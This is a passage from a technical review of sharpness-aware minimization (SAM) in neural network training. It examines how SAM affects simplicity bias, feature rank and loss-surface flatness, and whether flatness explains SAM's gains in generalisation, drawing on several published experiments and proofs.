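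The importance-weighting effect changes how much each example counts. Under ERM, example A gets 28% of the total weight because the easy feature already classifies it well. LSAM raises this to 55%, which makes the weights more even and gives more influence to example A, which the hard feature gets wrong. Group weighting does something similar for rare groups, but LSAM does it without group labels.

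The learning-rate effect changes how fast the model learns each feature. In LSAM's gradient, the direction that improves the hard feature has a coefficient of 0.89 and the direction that improves the easy feature has 0.51, whereas both are 1 under ERM. LSAM therefore learns the hard feature about 1.7 times as fast relative to the easy feature, and this holds for every example in the batch.

For a batch of one and a closely related loss, e^(−yf), Springer and colleagues also derived a simple rule for the importance weights. SAM multiplies each example's weight by approximately

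e^(ρ‖∇f‖)

where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient of the score. For LSAM this is the length of the vector (Φ_easy, Φ_hard). At ρ = 0.5, the factor is 7.9 for example A and 2.0 for example B, so the example with the stronger internal signals gains more. In a network of several linear layers, ‖∇f‖² is a weighted sum of the squared signal lengths in all layers. With ReLU units the weights in that sum vary between inputs, and the rule is harder to interpret.

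Springer and colleagues then tested whether these effects cause the improvement. They trained the toy network with ordinary gradient descent but changed one part of the gradient by hand. They isolated importance weighting by calculating λ with a fixed ratio v_hard/v_easy and leaving the mixture of feature directions alone. They isolated the learning-rate effect by fixing the ratio in the mixture and leaving λ alone. Each change alone lowered the error on the spiral by a similar amount. With both changes together, the network matched LSAM's results, so the two effects account for the whole benefit in this problem.

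The evidence from real networks is more limited. Springer and colleagues trained networks with standard SAM on CelebA and Waterbirds, and found that importance weights were more even at the perturbed weights than at the network's actual weights. Using probes to estimate how well each feature fitted each image, they also found that SAM gave more weight to images that the hard feature fitted badly. These results confirm that the importance-weighting effect occurs outside the toy problem, but not that it caused the lower probing errors. They could not test the learning-rate effect because standard SAM perturbs every layer, so they would have needed to know how each layer represents each feature. They conjecture that this effect contributes.

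### From better features to better accuracy

A lower probing error doesn't guarantee a higher worst-group accuracy, because the probe learns from balanced, labelled data while the network's own last layer learns from skewed data. A SAM network could represent bird type very well and still have a last layer that relies on the background. This may explain why SAM improved both features on CelebA here, yet gave no reliable gain in worst-group accuracy on the same dataset in the experiments described earlier. If so, SAM should help most when researchers retrain the last layer on balanced data. This fits an earlier result on Waterbirds, where plain SAM with such retraining slightly outperformed a version designed for small groups.

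Springer and colleagues' DomainBed experiment has a similar limitation. After the usual training, they fitted a new last layer using labelled images from the hidden domain. The test therefore measures how useful the features are when labels from the new domain are available, which is an easier problem than domain generalisation. The table gives accuracy (%), averaged over the choice of hidden domain.

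| Dataset | ERM | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| PACS | 91.4 | 92.7 |
| VLCS | 82.2 | 83.8 |

SAM scored higher on all 12 hidden domains, by 0.3 to 2.9 points. In Cha and colleagues' tests on the same three datasets, SAM beat their rerun of ERM by 1.6 to 2.1 points without using any labels from the hidden domain. The similar gains suggest that much of SAM's advantage on these datasets comes from the features, although the two studies trained their networks differently. Springer and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, and SAM again had more settings to choose from. They also left out TerraIncognita, where SAM's results are least consistent. Because nobody has labelled easy and hard features in these images, the experiment tests the general quality of the features, not the balance between easy and hard ones.

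*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring the practical benefit. On a Waterbirds test set with balanced groups, SAM improved accuracy by 6.21%. Training on the harder examples twice improved it by 5.8%, so a simple change to the data achieved most of SAM's gain. However, balanced accuracy can rise without any improvement in the worst group's accuracy.

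### SAM also removes directions

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks generally have fewer features after SAM. Its measure, the feature rank, is the number of independent directions that account for 99% of the variation in a layer's outputs across many inputs. For a ResNet-18 on three image datasets, the rank fell steadily as ρ rose, while the test error fell and then rose again. In a public vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the rank at the last layer was 680 after ordinary training and 617 after SAM. The only exception in the ImageNet comparison was one layer of a different kind of network, where SAM raised the rank from 301 to 477.

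In a two-layer ReLU network they traced the cause. For a single example, the ‖g‖ in SAM's approximate penalty of ρ‖g‖ is the size of the network's error times the length of the gradient of its output. That length grows with the activity of the hidden units. Each SAM step therefore contains a part that lowers the input to every active unit, by an amount proportional to

ηρ × (size of the error) × (the unit's activity)

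The rest of the step counteracts this push on units needed to fit the data. The other units drift below zero and switch off. In a network with 100 hidden units and a target that three units could produce, only 10 units stayed active on at least one training example at ρ = 0.6. The weights grew as ρ rose, so this effect differs from weight decay. The cause is less clear in larger networks. In one vision transformer, most of the reduction came from the attention layers, and no units switched off.

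A network can represent features better while using fewer directions. It needs only two directions to hold the two features of CelebA, and SAM may remove directions that repeat information. A transfer test by Andriushchenko and colleagues supports this reading. They took features from networks trained on one dataset and used them to classify images from another by nearest neighbours, and SAM's lower-rank features worked better.

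Low rank does not seem to cause SAM's improvement in accuracy. On a task of matching images to captions, Andriushchenko and colleagues forced a low rank by narrowing the last layer of an ordinary network. The error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one matching direction and rose from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other. SAM lowered the two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points. They conclude that the low rank is a useful side effect, and leave open which change in the features improves accuracy.

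### Does SAM weaken simplicity bias or strengthen it?

Four later theoretical papers bear on this question, all using much simplified networks.

Nguyen and colleagues studied a small convolutional network on data with a strong feature, present in most examples, and a weak one, present in all of them. They proved that early in training, for small ρ and η, SAM learns the two features more evenly than gradient descent does. SAM still learns the strong feature first, so it reduces simplicity bias without removing it.

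The gap may be smaller partly because SAM learns later. In their simulation, gradient descent picked up the strong feature around step 250 and SAM around step 450, and a network that has learned little of either feature has a small gap. But from about step 500, SAM had also learned more of the weak feature than gradient descent, which delay can't explain. Nguyen and colleagues see their result as complementary to that of Springer and colleagues, because it concerns how evenly SAM learns the same features and it applies to test data similar to the training data.

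Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization in LLMs*, proved a similar result for a simplified attention layer, the main component of language models. The layer learns features one after another, strongest first, and SAM spreads the learning times more evenly. However, the theorem requires ρ to be smaller than about 0.87 times the starting weight, and within that limit SAM hardly changes the relative learning times. For a starting weight of 0.01, a ρ of half the limit, and two features of strengths 1 and 0.5, we can compare how long each feature takes to reach half its final size. According to their formulas, SAM slows both features by about 39%, and the weaker one takes 4.012 times as long as the stronger one, compared with 4.017 under gradient descent. Their simulations show a larger effect, which the proof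 doesn't explain.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, found that the effect can depend on when training stops. They studied diagonal linear networks, the simplified model described earlier, on data where a straight boundary separates the classes. SAM relies first on the minor inputs and only gradually shifts to the major ones, which Moon and colleagues attribute to its division by ‖g‖. If training continued indefinitely, SAM and gradient descent would reach the same classifier, so in this model a long enough run would erase SAM's early reliance on weak features.

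Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, argue, contrary to Springer and colleagues, that SAM strengthens simplicity bias. They analyse which minima are stable, meaning that training can stay in them. A minimum is more stable if the examples' losses curve in the same directions, which happens when the network uses the same few features for many examples. SAM's stability condition is stricter than that of ordinary training, so it rules out more of the complicated solutions. In experiments with a two-layer network, the number of directions needed to account for 90% of the variation in its features fell from 6.2 after ordinary training to 5.6 with SAM at ρ = 0.1.

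That is a small drop, and Chang and Khanna do not report how much results varied between runs. Their analysis replaces the changing gradient length in SAM's formula with a constant and treats the loss near a minimum as a bowl. Their measure of how closely the examples' curvatures align fell from 134 to 66 under SAM, although in theory SAM favours aligned solutions. They explain that a flatter minimum needs less alignment to be stable.

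Much of the disagreement comes from using "simple" in two senses. In Chang and Khanna's problem, the label depends on only two of the inputs, so a network that uses more is relying on irrelevant ones or memorising examples. In the line-and-spiral problem, the harder feature predicts the label perfectly, and ignoring it loses information. SAM could discourage memorising and still help a network learn a second useful feature. An experiment to separate these effects would need irrelevant inputs and a redundant but useful feature in the same data, with probes for both at several values of ρ.

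## Is flatness the reason SAM helps?

Probably only in part. SAM usually reaches flatter minima than ordinary training (ERM), but sharpness predicts generalisation well only among similar networks, and no experiment has isolated lower sharpness as the source of SAM's gains. The usual explanation combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- SAM finds flatter minima.
- Flatter minima generalise better.
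- SAM generalises better because its minima are flatter.

SAM could find flatter minima and improve generalisation without the flatness causing the improvement. If its uphill step mainly helps networks learn neglected features, as the feature-balancing account suggests, the flatter minimum might be a side effect.

### Does SAM find flatter minima?

SAM usually finds flatter minima, as measured by λmax. Foret and colleagues saw λmax fall from about 24 to about 1, and most of Deng and Pang's 900 networks became flatter as ρ rose. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared SAM with stochastic weight averaging (SWA) on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet, and on summarising Python code with a graph network, which treats a program as linked nodes. On CIFAR-100, λmax after ordinary training was about 2.5 times its value after SAM or SWA. Averaging the weights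 from a SAM run gave the flattest and most accurate network on both tasks, although SAM made weight averaging worse in Cha and colleagues' DomainBed tests.

λmax gives an incomplete picture, though. Kaddour and colleagues also measured the loss along a straight line through the SAM solution and the ordinary one. A move from the SAM solution a tenth of the way towards the ordinary solution gave about twice the loss of an equal move in the opposite direction, while the loss around the SWA solution was about the same on both sides. On the code task, SAM ended at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions, and its training loss was much higher than that of ordinary training. It still scored better on test data.

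SAM can also stop at a minimum that isn't flat when a flat one is available. Schliserman and colleagues proved this for convex losses. For example, let the loss be a bowl with a flat bottom, equal to zero for weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and ½(|w| − 0.3)² outside that range. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, SAM moves a weight at 0.301 uphill to 0.351, where the gradient is 0.051, and uses that gradient to update the original weight to about 0.296. The gradient there is zero, so SAM has no uphill direction and stops. But a move of 0.05 to the right would still raise the loss. An exact solver for SAM's objective would continue to 0.25, where no move of that length raises the loss.

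Gradient noise between batches makes such an abrupt stop less likely in a real network, and measured λmax is mostly lower with SAM. The claim that SAM finds flatter minima is therefore well supported for image classifiers, if "flatter" means a lower λmax. Later experiments show that other measures of flatness can lead to a different conclusion.

### Forty measures compared

The best-known evidence that flatter minima generalise better comes from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values each of batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss, so that the loss could not be used to predict which network would do best. They then calculated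 40 measures for each network and compared them with its generalisation gap, here the test error minus the training error.

They scored each measure with a rank correlation, τ, which is the share of all pairs of networks that the measure ranks in the same order as the gap, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. But a measure can score well on τ for a trivial reason. One that detected only depth, for example, would have τ = 0.36. They therefore also calculated τ among networks that differ in just one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. This controlled score would be only 0.11 for the depth-only measure.

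| Measure | τ, all networks | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound, absolute | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Average sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on the layers' largest singular values | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The best measure allows each weight to change in proportion to its size, much as Adaptive SAM does. It finds the largest proportional change, in the worst direction, that keeps the training error at or below 10%. The smaller this change, the sharper the network. Its τ of 0.484 means it ranked 74% of pairs correctly. It worked best when networks differed in depth (τ = 0.82), learning rate (0.76) or weight decay (0.74), and worst when they differed in dropout (0.15).

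A correlation like this could arise because one setting changes both sharpness and the gap. Jiang and colleagues tested for this by measuring how much information sharpness still gave about the gap once they knew up to two of the settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054, the highest of all the measures but still small. The study covered only small convolutional classifiers on two image datasets, without data augmentation.

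Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting it covers, and that averaging results can hide settings where it always fails. They tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments. The two networks in each pair differed in one setting, such as having three layers or four, and the researchers repeated each comparison with different random seeds. Each measure had at least one such change where it always wrongly predicted which network would generalise better. One flatness measure did well when depth rose from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that many generalisation measures are fragile, and includes flatness measures in its comparison.

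The worst-case standard is very strict, and no competing measure met it either. Dziugaite and colleagues found that several flatness measures did well on average. Their results weaken the case for a general law linking flatness to generalisation, but the two may still tend to go together among similar networks.

### Larger and newer networks

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on current kinds of model and included tests under distribution shift. Its main measure was the worst-case rise in loss on groups of 256 training examples, with each weight's change limited in proportion to its size, which removes the rescaling problem.

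They also calculated a version that first puts every network's output scores on a common scale. Without this step, a network can look flatter just because it is more confident. If a classifier gives a training example a score of 5 for the right label, the curvature of the logistic loss with respect to that score is 0.0066. Doubling all the scores changes no predictions but reduces the curvature to 0.000045.

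The table shows how sharpness correlated with test error. A negative correlation means that the sharper networks made fewer errors.

| Networks | Number | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Regularisation, augmentation, learning rate | Near zero or negative, on ImageNet and on shifted images |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | Learning rate, epochs, weight decay and others | No useful link on ImageNet, consistently negative on three shifted sets |
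| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 50 | Random seed only | Never above 0.04, even where errors ranged from 45% to 95% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Learning rate, SAM's ρ, augmentation | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 200 | The same | Mostly weak, −0.68 without rescaled scores |

The CIFAR-10 analysis kept only networks with at most 1% training error, so that the measure would reflect curvature near a minimum.

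Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether flatness correlated strongly with generalisation across all the networks. They also looked for a weaker pattern, in which the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. Neither pattern held in any of the five pools.

Among the fine-tuned CLIP networks, the flatter ones did worse on drawings and unusual photographs, contrary to the conventional view that flatness helps with domain shift. The learning rate may explain this. A high learning rate made the networks flatter, but it also moved them further from the original CLIP features, which came from a much larger dataset and were better suited to unfamiliar images.

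Among the ResNets trained with the same augmentation, sharpness strongly predicted test error, but the pattern broke down when networks with different augmentation were compared. The same data can therefore support both sides. Suppose two networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 6% and 7%, and two trained with augmentation have sharpness 3 and 4 and errors of 4% and 5%. Within each group, the flatter network has the lower error. Across all four networks, however, this is true of only two of the six possible pairs, so τ is −0.33 overall.

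These negative correlations don't show that flattening a network harms it, since the learning rate can produce a negative correlation as well as a positive one. The CLIP networks also differed in ordinary training settings, and the study did not compare SAM with ERM. The study does show that sharpness can't be used to pick the best network from a mixed collection. It also fits the result of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, whose SAM networks trained with large batches were flatter than ERM networks trained with small ones but made more test errors.

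### Equally flat networks, one of which only memorises

A small artificial problem can show whether flatness is enough for good generalisation, which a correlation study can't. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) used inputs of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, where the correct output is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs, and measured sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

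When a network with squared loss fits the data perfectly, this sum of eigenvalues is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. If the hidden units have bias terms (adjustable constants added to their inputs), that squared length is at least 2√31 on this data, so the sum is at least 4√31, or about 22.3. Networks that compute very different functions can reach this minimum, so the sum does not distinguish between them. One such network uses four hidden units to compute the product and is right on every input. Another has a separate hidden unit for each training example, which responds only to that example. It outputs 0 for every other input, so it is wrong on all but 100 of the billion inputs.

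Wen and colleagues then trained four versions of the network using SAM with one example at a time.

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with bias terms, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance began to worsen after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden signals of each example, SAM generalised almost perfectly, even though there were equally flat solutions that memorised the training data. Something other than low sharpness must therefore have led SAM to the solution that generalised.

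The first and third rows support flatness. Without bias terms, the flattest solutions provably generalise once the number of examples is slightly more than proportional to the number of network inputs. The results cover only tiny networks on artificial data, and the gradient-descent baseline used weight decay. They do not show how often a deep network could memorise its training data at minimal sharpness.

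Andriushchenko and Flammarion give an even simpler example. For a linear classifier with m = 1, the worst-case rise in loss depends only on the lengths of the training inputs and the scores the classifier gives them. Two classifiers that give the training examples the same scores are therefore equally sharp, even if they score new examples differently.

### A setting where SAM can only lose

Among the convex problems that Schliserman and colleagues constructed are some where SAM generalises worse than gradient descent. Their starting point is a loss in which each example is a random string of 0s and 1s, and a weight adds to the loss only where the string has a 1:

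loss = ½ × (sum of squared weights at the positions marked 1)

With n training examples and 2ⁿ positions, there is a better than even chance that some position is 0 in every training example. Setting the weight at that position to 1 then doesn't change the training loss. But half of new examples have a 1 at that position, so the average loss on new data is ¼. Schliserman and colleagues modify the loss so that a bad solution like this is also perfectly flat within a chosen radius.

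For SAM they chain many such traps together. Each update adds an error of about ηρ in a new direction that the training data cannot check. After T steps these errors combine like perpendicular sides, and the loss on new data is at least of the order

η²ρ²T

At η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, this is 0.25 after 10,000 steps, ignoring a constant factor. Gradient descent avoids the problem because it never makes the uphill move, and it has the best possible guarantee on problems of this type.

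The proof for SAM needs a network with 2ⁿ × T weights, where n is the number of training examples and T is the number of training steps. With 10 examples and 10,000 steps, that is about 10 million weights, but with 50 examples it is over 10¹⁹, far more than any network has. Gradient descent is also already optimal in this setting, so SAM cannot do better. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about image classifiers, where ordinary training overfits and SAM often helps.

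### Does sharpness depend on the function learned?

Sharpness might also reflect how complicated the learned function is. Mason-Williams and colleagues argue for this, calling it a function-centric view. They began with seven standard test problems for optimisers, where the best solution is known. The minimum of the Sphere function, a simple bowl, is flat and the minimum of the Rosenbrock function is sharp, but each is the correct solution to its problem.

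They then trained networks to separate two classes of points and varied how tightly the boundary had to fit between them. Tighter boundaries led to sharper minima and took longer to learn, but the networks could still classify new points perfectly. A sharp minimum therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network has memorised its training data.

Their largest experiments trained ResNets, VGGs and vision transformers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet. They compared plain training with weight decay, augmentation and SAM, using the same random seeds for each. The regularised networks often ended at sharper minima than the plain ones, and also tended to be more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to corrupted images. The link between flatness and a small generalisation gap was strong among the plain networks but disappeared among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

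These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that SAM lowers λmax, because the studies measured different things. Mason-Williams and colleagues avoided λmax because of the rescaling problem. One of their measures, the Fisher–Rao norm, is calculated from the gradients of the loss multiplied by the weights. These gradients shrink as a network fits its training data more closely. A plain network with near-zero training loss can therefore look flat partly because it is very confident, while a regularised one with a higher training loss looks sharp. Comparing the networks at equal training loss, as Jiang and colleagues did, would show how much of the difference this explains.

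The function-centric view is also hard to test, because Mason-Williams and colleagues use "function complexity" for several properties, such as a tight boundary or the precision a solution needs. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that sharpness means different things in networks trained in different ways.

### Does the flatness produce the gain?

SAM's uphill step changes several things at once, including the sharpness, the disagreement between examples' gradients and the features the network learns, so SAM's success doesn't prove that flatness helps. If SAM failed to help, that wouldn't settle the question either. Jiang and colleagues considered testing each generalisation measure by training networks to reduce it, but decided that a negative result would be hard to interpret, because the extra objective could make training harder or ordinary training might already be reducing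 the same quantity.

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to show how a measure can predict errors without causing them. This classifier separates two classes with the widest possible margin, and a known bound on its errors grows with the length of its weight vector. But doubling that vector after training leaves every prediction the same. The short vector results from the data and the training method. Low sharpness could likewise accompany good generalisation without causing it.

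Kaddour and colleagues provide evidence that real networks can improve without reaching flatter minima, and that flatter minima don't always bring better scores. On the code task, SWA scored better than ordinary training with about the same λmax, while SAM found a flatter minimum than SWA but scored about the same. If lower λmax were the whole explanation, SAM should have outscored SWA. Across 42 tasks in vision, language and graph learning, SAM beat SWA on most language tasks, while SWA did better on graph tasks. Which method worked, and whether either helped, depended on both the dataset and the type of network.

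### An explanation based on simple solutions

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute SAM's gains to a tendency to reach simple solutions, which they proved for the diagonal linear network, the simplified model described earlier. When this model has more coefficients than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. At any of these, every example's gradient is zero, so their version of SAM makes no uphill move and stays where it is. SAM and ERM therefore have the same solutions available and differ only in which one they reach.

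Suppose there is one training example, with inputs (2, 1) and correct output 2. To fit it exactly, the coefficients must satisfy 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. The table compares three exact fits and gives the lowest relative curvature at which the network can represent each one.

| Coefficients (β₁, β₂) | Sum of sizes | Curvature | Prediction for new inputs (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
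| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If only the first input matters, the right coefficients are (1, 0) and the right prediction is 0. Gradient descent ends near (0.8, 0.4) from large starting weights and close to (1, 0) from very small ones. According to the theorem, SAM acts like multiplying the starting weights by e^(−ρΔ). For m = 1, Δ is typically about equal to the training loss summed over the whole run, and for SAM on the full training set of n examples it is about 1/n of that. With ρ = 0.1, a total loss of 10 and n = 20, the starting weights shrink to 37% of their size for m = 1, but only to 95% on the full set.

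In this example the flattest fit, (0, 2), makes the worst prediction, so favouring simple solutions is not the same as favouring flat ones, though the two coincide on other data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed uncorrelated inputs with equal variance and found that a suitably rescaled average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while the worst-case version equals the largest absolute value. So (3, 0, 0) is flatter than (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) by the average measure but sharper by the worst-case measure. Which measure predicts generalisation depends on how many inputs matter. They also trained 200 such networks on a problem where a tenth of the inputs mattered, and even the best sharpness measure had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss.

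Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar preference in a ReLU network with 100 hidden units, trained to fit a curve through 12 points. SAM produced simpler curves than ERM, and they varied less between random starts. For deep networks the evidence is indirect. The theory can explain why SAM still helps when it runs only at the end of training, since some loss remains and SAM's effect can still build up. It fits less well with the results of starting with SAM and switching to ERM. The loss is highest early in training, so most of SAM's effect should build up then and survive the switch. But in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-100 experiment, networks that switched within the first 70% of training lost SAM's benefit.
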